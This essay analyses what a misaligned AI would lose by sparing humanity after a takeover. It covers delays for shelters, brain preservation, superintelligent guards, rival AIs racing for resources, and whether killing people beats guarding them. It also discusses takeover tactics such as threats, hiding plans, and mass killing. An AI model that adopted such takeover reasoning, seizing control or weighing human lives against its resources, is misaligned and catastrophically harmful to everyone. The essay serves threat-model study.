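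By Ord's figures, an AI would lose a billionth of the reachable universe by delaying five and a half years, and a trillionth by delaying two days. Greenblatt's guess that sparing Earth would take less than a billionth is therefore consistent with his estimate of a three-year delay. His guess of a trillionth for keeping people only as uploads implies that the AI could collect and record everyone with a delay of just two days.

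Sparing Earth may delay the AI by more than three years. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* pointed out that the AI has to choose early whether to use Earth as its base for expansion or to start from the Moon and then Mercury, where some delays are harder to avoid. Suppose industry doubles every year both on Earth and in space, and the AI stops at nine doublings on Earth to limit the heat. A space industry that began with a terawatt of equipment would catch up four years later, and one that began with a gigawatt would catch up 14 years later. With a 14-year delay, the AI would lose about 2.5 billionths of the reachable universe, or 42 galaxies.

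Those figures are maximums, because factories on Earth could keep sending equipment into space while held at the limit. If industry doubled every week instead of every year, the 14 years would shrink to 14 weeks.

### Expand, pause, build shelters, resume

Greenblatt replied to the commenter that the AI doesn't have to start from the Moon, because it can grow at full speed on Earth and stop only to move people into shelters. It has to pause only while people are on their way and the damage outside would otherwise kill them, and it can improve the shelters later, as it gets richer. His estimate of under a month assumes that AI takes off fairly quickly.

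The AI gains by building the shelters late, because a larger industry finishes them sooner. The bare minimum of 18 tonnes per person comes to 1.5 × 10¹⁴ kilograms for everyone. If making each kilogram takes 100 million joules, which is more than steel needs and less than aluminium, the whole job takes 1.5 × 10²² joules. With all of industry working on it, the pause would last

- about four and a half months after six doublings from today's energy use, when industry runs at 1.3 × 10¹⁵ watts
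- 17 days after nine doublings, when it runs at 10¹⁶ watts.

Each further doubling would halve the pause, but by then the heat would be killing people who were still outside. So a pause of a few weeks looks reasonable if the AI times it well, but a careless AI could easily need several months. The AI could also build in stages, starting with living space and equipment for recycling air and water. These make up only 4.5 of the 18 tonnes, and at nine doublings the AI could make them in about four days. It could then build growing chambers while people ate stored food.

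Gathering people into shelters might take longer than building the shelters. Airlines carry about five billion passengers a year, so today's aircraft would need around 20 months to fly everybody once. Taking everyone into orbit at a hundred people per rocket would require 82 million launches, or more than 30 a second for a month. The AI would do much better to put the first shelters near where people already live, cool the shelters, and move people off the planet later if it wanted the planet.

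The faster industry grows, the more the time spent gathering people adds to the pause. If industry doubles every year, three years pass between the sixth doubling and the ninth, and the AI can move people in while it keeps expanding. If it doubles every week, the same growth takes three weeks, and the AI probably has to stop and wait for people to arrive.

### Stopping to scan everyone instead

Scanning people's brains would take far too long to do during a pause in the AI's expansion, unless it had much faster microscopes. At the speed of the Harvard team that imaged a cubic millimetre, one microscope would need about 1.1 million years to scan a single brain. An AI in a hurry would have to preserve the brains, resume its expansion, and scan them when it had more equipment.

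Preserving a brain takes little material. If the chemicals and a container weigh 10 kilograms, that is 1/1,800 of the mass of a minimal place in a habitat. An industry that had doubled nine times would need 17 days to make the habitats but only about 14 minutes to make the preservation kits.

But a robot still has to reach each person. If preserving one brain takes a robot four hours, preserving eight billion would take 32 billion robot-hours. Fifty million robots, the number that *AI 2027*'s production figures suggested for mid-2030, would need 27 days. Five billion robots would need less than seven hours.

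This helps explain Greenblatt's estimate that keeping bodies alive would cost between one and a thousand times as much as making uploads. If manufacturing is the slow part, building shelters takes about a thousand times longer than making uploads. If reaching people is the slow part, the two delays are nearly the same. Reaching people seems more likely to be the slow part for an AI that acts early, with few robots, and manufacturing for one that waits until its industry is enormous.

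### Whole galaxies

The commenter who raised the Moon and Mercury accepted that the share was small but objected that it still meant "a lotta galaxies". That is true, since a billionth of the reachable universe is 17 or 18 galaxies. Even Greenblatt's one-month delay loses a quarter of a galaxy on average. If a galaxy has a hundred billion stars, that is about three stars for every person alive, and a year's delay loses about 37 per person.

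A commenter under *on eating the sun*, a forum essay about AIs using up the Sun for computers, calculated that a two-year delay would lose 0.00000004 percent of the universe, or 200 galaxies. The percentage agrees with Ord's, but 200 overstates the number of galaxies, which should be about six. Two hundred is roughly the result of applying the percentage to all the galaxies that telescopes could in principle observe, about 400 billion, but more than 95 percent of those are already out of reach.

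Somebody replied by asking why losing those galaxies was horrifying, since nobody is doing anything with them and they would take billions of years to reach. That is a fair question to ask a person, but the wait would not make the loss matter less to an AI that values a galaxy in ten billion years as much as one today.

For an AI like that, the delay is far more expensive than anything people use afterwards. The commenter who calculated that each living person displaces about 10³⁹ operations a second thought this ruled out living humans after a takeover. But that estimate counts only the eight tonnes of matter set aside for each person and leaves out delay. Three average stars have a mass of about 3 × 10³⁰ kilograms, and at the commenter's 10³⁵ operations per kilogram they could perform

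3 × 10³⁰ kg × 10³⁵ operations a second per kg ≈ 3 × 10⁶⁵ operations a second

which is 26 orders of magnitude more than the eight tonnes could. An AI that counts lost operations should care almost entirely about the month and hardly at all about the matter in people's homes.

What the AI gains by waiting determines whether it should consider the share it loses or the amount. Ord uses shares because the benefits he has in mind grow in proportion to the total. If a year's delay makes the probes faster, or the whole project likelier to succeed, by more than one part in 5 billion, the gain outweighs the loss, even for someone who values each additional galaxy as much as the last.

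Some of an AI's reasons for sparing people grow in proportion to what it stands to lose. Christiano suggested that an AI might be in a simulation that rewards it for kindness. If it saw even one chance in a billion that killing people would lose it everything, avoiding that risk would be worth more than 60 times what it lost by waiting a month. This ratio doesn't depend on how many galaxies the AI could reach, because the expected loss from the risk and the loss from waiting both grow with that number. The number of galaxies also doesn't matter if an AI sets aside a fixed share of whatever it has for people.

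The size of the loss does matter if the AI places a fixed value on each life. An AI that valued a person as much as one star would not wait even a month, because it would lose three stars per person. An AI that valued a person as much as 100 stars would wait up to two years and eight months. It would build shelters, but might refuse to spare Earth if that really took three years.

Some AIs would lose almost nothing by waiting. Distant groups of galaxies will eventually be too far apart to exchange signals, so an AI that spread across all of them would split into parts that could not communicate. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) points out that a civilisation that valued staying connected would gain little by expanding beyond the largest cluster it could hold together. Gravity binds the Milky Way to about 54 other galaxies, so the expansion of the universe will never carry them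 away. An AI content with those galaxies could wait a million years and still reach all of them.

### An AI that can't wait

Distant galaxies are worth almost nothing to an AI that discounts the future steeply. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, something it will get in 1,000 years has less than a twenty-thousandth of the value it would have now, and most galaxies are billions of years away. By waiting, the AI loses time at the start, when its plans are worth most to it. A one-month delay reduces their value by 0.08 percent, which is over 50 million times the share of galaxies lost in that month.

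If the AI discounts the future at any rate above 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year, a delay loses it more value through discounting than through cosmic expansion. Even a preference for the present too weak to affect any human decision would be enough.

An AI that means to spread to other galaxies might preserve people's brains but not keep people alive, because preserving brains could delay it less. If preserving everyone's brains took two days, the AI would lose about 0.005 percent of the value of its plans, compared with 0.08 percent for a month spent on shelters. An AI willing to lose at most 0.01 percent would preserve the brains and let the people die.

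### Rivals racing for shares

A patient AI can be in just as much of a hurry if it has rivals. Take two AIs with equal industries that each double at a steady rate. One stops to look after people and the other doesn't, and in the end they divide everything in proportion to the size of their industries. With a pause of t and a doubling time of T, the AI that stopped gets

1 ÷ (1 + 2^(t ÷ T))

of the total:

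| Length of pause | Its share if industry doubles every year | Its share if industry doubles every week |
|---|---|---|
| Two days | 49.9% | 45% |
| One month | 48.6% | 5% |
| One year | 33% | Almost nothing |

If one of the two AIs pauses for a month, together they lose at most one part in 66 billion of the reachable universe. But if industry doubles every week, the AI that pauses loses nine-tenths of what it would have had. It would lose only a tenth if it preserved brains in two days instead. The real outcome could be worse for it than the table shows, because a rival with 20 times as much industry might refuse to divide anything.

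This is why Christiano ranks conflict between powerful AIs as the most likely cause of human death after a takeover. An AI with a slight preference for human survival would give up a billionth of its resources to keep humans alive, but nowhere near most of its resources.

The danger is much smaller if industry grows slowly. If it doubles every year, a month's pause loses the AI about 3 percent of what it would otherwise have had. That is still far more than an AI with only a slight concern for people would give up, but one with a substantial concern could accept it.

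Rivals could also agree to stop together. *on eating the sun* distinguishes AIs that coordinate, and so act like a single agent, from AIs that compete for resources and control. Coordinating AIs would still want to develop technology quickly, but might avoid decisions that are hard to reverse. Competing AIs have a strong incentive to turn whatever they can reach into machines, until one of them wins or the strongest make a deal.

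An agreement among AIs would not necessarily help people. A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* imagined several AIs agreeing on how to divide the universe and leaving humanity out of the negotiations. If the AIs did agree to pause for people's sake, and all of them kept to it, no AI's share would change. But each would have to be sure that the others had really stopped. If industry doubled every week, one of two equal rivals that secretly resumed a week early would end up with two-thirds of everything.

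## Guarding living people or holding inert records

A delay is a one-time loss for the AI, but living people could endanger it for as long as any survive. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that this danger is enough reason to kill them even if the AI has no use for their matter or energy. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might have a chance against the AI even if people by themselves would not.

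The AI could make everything it builds robust against any rival that people might later create, or it could watch people closely enough to catch every attempt to create one, even while they try to defeat the surveillance. Soares expects killing everyone to be easier than either, and asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" He adds that an AI might kill everyone quite early, while it could still gain something by trading with people.

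Brain records would be safer for a misaligned AI to keep than living people, because a stored record can't build a computer, persuade a guard or escape. An AI that valued the information in people's brains but feared what people might do could use records to keep the information without the danger.

Some commenters thought the AI could prevent a rival more easily than by killing everyone. One suggested that it seize all the advanced computer chips. Another suggested that it destroy all human technology, since eight billion "cavemen" would not build a superintelligence any time soon. He or she admitted that this might be just as bad for most people, who depend on global supply chains to survive. A third thought that a superintelligence should worry more about its own successors, which would be far more capable than anything people could build. When somebody replied that it could have both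 problems, the third commenter agreed that human-built AIs might still matter if progress stalled soon after the first superintelligence, so that it couldn't pull far ahead.

### Several guards for each person

Shulman replied to Soares that the AI would have enough resources to give every person several superintelligent guards. He expected the guards to use little compared with people's own metabolism, and far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. They would be copies of machines the AI already used everywhere else, and could also help run people's homes and the local infrastructure. In another forum discussion, he described small drones that continually watch each person and can restrain any physical action, and controls inside all computers and robots. People could otherwise live their lives and be very rich.

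A rough estimate of the power this would take needs a few assumptions:

- Each person has five guards, which never sleep.
- Each guard's mind runs on 20 watts, like a human brain. A commenter on Soares's post used the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain ran on about that much, as proof that such efficiency is possible.
- One small camera drone per person is always in the air and uses 35 watts.

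Each person's guards then use

5 × 20 W + 35 W = 135 W

and guarding 8.2 billion people takes 1.1 × 10¹² watts. That is slightly more than the people's bodies use, so Shulman's comparison with metabolism is a little optimistic under these assumptions. But growing a full diet takes between 1 and 25 kilowatts per person, so the guards would add somewhere between half a percent and 14 percent to the power needed for food.

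Today's computers are much less efficient. A server with eight AI chips draws about 10 kilowatts, and if every guard needed a whole server, five guards would use 50 kilowatts. (This is probably too pessimistic, because one server can run many copies of a model at once.)

| Guards for each person | Power per person | Power for 8.2 billion people | Share of an industry using 10¹⁶ watts | Share of the Sun's output |
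|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 20 watts | 100 W | 8.2 × 10¹¹ W | 0.008% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Five at 20 watts, with a drone | 135 W | 1.1 × 10¹² W | 0.011% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Five with a server each | 50 kW | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ W | 4% | 1 × 10⁻¹² |

Shulman is right by a wide margin for an AI with a Dyson swarm if the guards are as efficient as brains. Even if they ran on today's servers, the guards would use only about a trillionth of the Sun's output. They would also need little matter. If all five had 80-kilogram bodies, they would add about 2 percent to the 18 tonnes needed for a minimal place in a habitat.

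An AI that has only just taken over might control only 2 × 10¹³ watts, as much as humanity uses now. The efficient guards with drones would use more than 5 percent of that, and the servers would need 20 times the total, so the AI would have to use fewer guards. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff for 16 million people, or one for every 180, as well as many informants. At that ratio, guards with a server each would use about 2 percent of the AI's power. But East Germany's government fell in 1989 despite its police, and an AI worried about a rival superintelligence would want a lower risk of failure.

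### How small the danger has to be

Shulman's drones came up in an argument about whether the AI would need to guard people at all. One participant thought it wouldn't even have to stop people from building computers, because if it had far more computing power than they could assemble on Earth, it could easily defeat any AI they trained.

Another participant was less sure that an AI with a trillion times as much computing power as a small rival would find it as harmless as an army of a billion soldiers would find an attack by a hundred. They thought the rival was unlikely to threaten the AI's existence. But the danger would matter if the AI stood to lose notably more from it than from killing everyone, and it might lose many orders of magnitude more.

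The two sides disagree about how much the AI's size protects it. If people secretly ran a one-megawatt data centre, an AI with 10¹⁶ watts of industry would have ten billion times as much power, an advantage a thousand times larger than the billion-strong army's. That would presumably decide an open fight. But a small rival would do better to look for a software flaw that let it take over the AI's machines, and copies of the same guard would probably share the same flaws. The AI has far more computing power with which to find such flaws first, but a single one it missed would be enough for the rival.

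The second participant's condition is easier to examine with symbols. Let g be the share of its resources that the AI uses on guards, q the chance that people ever break free, h the share of its resources that it would then lose, and k the share it would lose by killing everyone, including the risk that the attempt goes wrong. Guarding people is more costly than killing them if

g + q × h > k

For an AI with a Dyson swarm, guarding humans would take about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ of its resources, so the expected loss from a breakout could easily be larger. Christiano estimated that an advanced civilisation could bring its chance of serious trouble from humans well below one in a billion. If the chance of a breakout were exactly one in a billion, and a breakout lost the AI a thousandth of its resources, the expected loss would be a trillionth of them, more than 300 times what the guards use. The expected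 loss would rise to a billionth if a breakout lost the AI everything, and that is the most that an AI with what Greenblatt calls a "small" motivation would give up to keep people alive.

Powering the guards is therefore the easy part of the problem. For Shulman's answer to work for an AI that cares only slightly about people, the guards must be extremely reliable, or a breakout must do little damage.

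An AI that cares nothing for people, and expects no reward for sparing them, would kill them if guarding them took even slightly more resources than k. Shulman pointed to cooperation with aliens and the possibility of being in a simulation as possible sources of reward. He argued that these matter on the scale of the AI's whole civilisation, which has many orders of magnitude more resources than it would take to support and guard people.

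### Guarding people for billions of years

The second participant also doubted that the drones could contain people for long enough. They would have to do so for 10³⁶ years, which the participant remembered as how long life could last in this universe. In that time, someone as gifted as the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan might work out in their head how to program a superintelligence, tell others, and find a place the drones weren't watching to run it. People might also have much cleverer children.

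If the chance of a breakout is the same every year, the guards have to be absurdly reliable. To keep the total risk below 1 percent, the yearly chance can be at most about

- 1 in 30,000 for 300 years
- 1 in 500 billion for the five billion years the Sun has left
- 1 in 10³⁸ for 10³⁶ years.

But the yearly chance would probably fall as the AI grew. If it started at p and halved every year, the total over all time would be at most

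p + p/2 + p/4 + … = 2p

or twice the risk in the first year. Whether people's growing knowledge could keep up with the AI's growing lead is a matter of guesswork, but people confined to a fixed supply of energy and materials would be at a serious disadvantage against an AI that kept expanding.

The possible damage would also fall once the AI's probes had left for other galaxies at close to the speed of light, because a rival that started on Earth later couldn't catch them. The rival could still take over the solar system, but that would soon be a tiny share of what the AI owned. One exception is vacuum collapse, a hypothetical event in which empty space changes to a lower-energy state and the change spreads at nearly the speed of light. Shulman gave it as an example of what the guards would have to prevent, although current physics gives little reason to think people could cause it.

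The AI also doesn't have to keep people for 10³⁶ years. If it only wanted to let the people now alive finish their lives, it would need the guards for about a century. The second participant thought that keeping people only until the Sun died would lose essentially as much value as extinction, but that is a judgement about how good humanity's future could have been.

### Deaths during the takeover

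Before the AI has secured its power, it can't guard everyone, and people can still launch missiles, cut off electricity or train a competing AI. One commenter on Soares's post thought its argument about rivals applied only to this period. Christiano likewise thought a weak AI might struggle to make sure people were harmless without killing them. It might also threaten people to make them back down, and carry out the threats.

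In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimates that the takeover itself would kill 25 percent of people, with a 5 percent chance of extinction. This estimate includes cases where the AI has mostly won but exterminates most people to make its position safer. He also thinks mass deaths are more likely if there are many rogue AIs, because a pandemic is then more likely to help at least one of them.

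A commenter thought extinction was much more likely at this stage. An AI only a little smarter than humanity as a whole would have to worry about how people might counter it, and a deadly virus would make the rest of its plan simpler. It would only have to wait until there were enough robots to do without people. A takeover that spared humanity seemed plausible to the commenter only if a single AI became so powerful so quickly that it could take over with little effort.

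Greenblatt answered that killing people can make a takeover harder. If an AI is steadily gaining power, killing people would add uncertainty to its plan and provoke a stronger response, while waiting might let it win without a fight. He also questioned whether killing 90 percent of people would give the AI better odds than killing 30 percent. That probably depends on who dies, since the people who run power grids, armies and chip factories are a small part of the population.

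A detailed scan destroys the brain, so an AI that tried to record everyone during a takeover would provoke the same resistance as one that was killing them. It would do better to wait until people could no longer fight back, but by then security would be a much weaker reason to turn them into records.

### How hard it would be to kill everyone

Soares's comparison assumes that killing people is easier than watching them. In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, studied how an AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team started from the hypothesis that no scenario would show AI to be conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to prove this wrong with three kinds of attack:

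- Nuclear war would be catastrophic but would probably leave survivors. Even the world's 12,000 or more warheads could not irradiate all its farmland.
- A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. A combination of diseases might kill nearly everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
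- Some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide. A few hundred million tonnes of them could leave nowhere on Earth where people could live, if the AI managed to produce that much without being stopped.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed: extinction as a goal, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to win human help and hide its actions, and the ability to carry on without people. According to the RAND report, as quoted by The Sociable, extinction would not be plausible in these three scenarios unless somebody intended it. An industry that overheats the Earth, by contrast, could kill everyone without anyone intending it.

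RAND's findings somewhat weaken Soares's comparison. The AI has to search the whole planet to kill the last isolated survivors, which takes much of the same equipment as watching everyone. But it can stop searching once it has found them, while it has to keep watching for as long as people live. And if the AI only wants to prevent a rival superintelligence, it may not need to find the survivors, because some 800,000 people scattered across the world could not keep a modern chip industry going.

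The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI would seek control first, and could then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time. Taking control might require killing only a small share of the population. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, about 1,150 people died, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The same share of the world's population today, about 0.01 percent, would be about a million people.

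The example shows how few deaths it can take to gain control, but it also supports Shulman's position. After the surrender, Germany had to occupy the Netherlands for five years, and some of the Dutch kept resisting. Most of the Dutch could also expect to survive a surrender, whereas people who knew that an AI meant to kill everyone would have no reason to give up. The AI would therefore have to hide its plans or credibly promise to let them live.

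### What people could still do

How much guarding people need depends on what the AI lets them do:

| Arrangement | What people can do | What the AI has to guard against |
|---|---|---|
| Free on Earth | Build computers, train AIs and make weapons | Rival AIs and attacks |
| Watched on Earth | Live much as they do now, with controls on computers and laboratories | People who evade or subvert the guards |
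| Confined to habitats | Live and work with whatever the AI supplies | Sabotage and smuggled equipment |
| Running as uploads | Think, talk and act inside a computer | Escape into other computers |
| Stored as records | Nothing | Theft, copying and damage by others |

People on Earth have a whole planet to hide in, with metal ores and sunlight almost everywhere, so watching them probably takes the most guards. In a habitat, the AI controls every chip and tool that comes in. If everyone lived in Stanford toruses (820,000 stations of 10,000 people each), the AI could also cut communication between stations to keep a revolt from spreading. The residents would depend on the AI for power, and without power the air in a small habitat becomes unsafe within a day.

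Keeping people in habitats takes less guarding than leaving them on Earth, but more material and power. It might still suit an AI that wanted Earth for its industry.

Running uploads are harder to classify. The AI could pause an upload, inspect it or slow it down, which it can't do to a living person. But it would be putting people inside a computer when it might want to keep them away from computers. An upload that escaped could copy itself and, on fast enough hardware, think much faster than any human. If security were the AI's main concern, it would probably leave uploads paused.

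### Stealing and reviving records

A record does nothing by itself, but somebody else could steal it. A thief could copy the record and leave the original in place, so the AI might never find out, whereas guards would notice if someone took a person from where they live.

Another AI would have several reasons to want a copy of the records. If the first AI meant to sell people to aliens, a rival with the same records could undercut it until the price fell close to the cost of making a copy. The rival could also revive people to collect any payment for keeping humanity alive. It could conceivably revive engineers to help it fight, but an AI that could steal from a superintelligence would have little use for them. A living population might be more useful, since the rival could smuggle weapons or software to people already in place.

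People stored as records could be stolen and used as hostages, a danger they would not face if they had died without being recorded. Greenblatt mentions that an AI might harm humans to threaten somebody who cares about them, and thinks the results would probably be worse than death. Whoever stole an archive could also make any number of copies of each person in it.

Encryption would make theft much harder. If every person's record had its own 256-bit key, the keys for 8.2 billion people would take

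8.2 × 10⁹ × 32 bytes ≈ 2.6 × 10¹¹ bytes

or about 260 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The AI could then spread the archive over many sites and concentrate on guarding the keys. But losing every copy of the keys would mean losing everyone, and each extra copy gives a thief another chance. Cryptographers have a way around this, which is to split a key into, say, twenty pieces so that any ten restore it and nine reveal nothing. A thief who had already copied the encrypted records could still keep them and hope that someone eventually found a flaw in the cipher.

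Guarding the archive would take far less power than guarding people. If the AI kept it at twenty sites with a million guards at each, all as efficient as human brains, they would use

20 × 10⁶ × 20 W = 4 × 10⁸ W

or 400 megawatts, about a two-thousandth of what five such guards for every living person would use.

The AI can't encrypt preserved brains, so anyone who steals one can scan it. But a thief would have to take a brain away and cut it up to copy it, so the AI would know it was missing. Stealing all the brains would mean moving 11 million tonnes of tissue.
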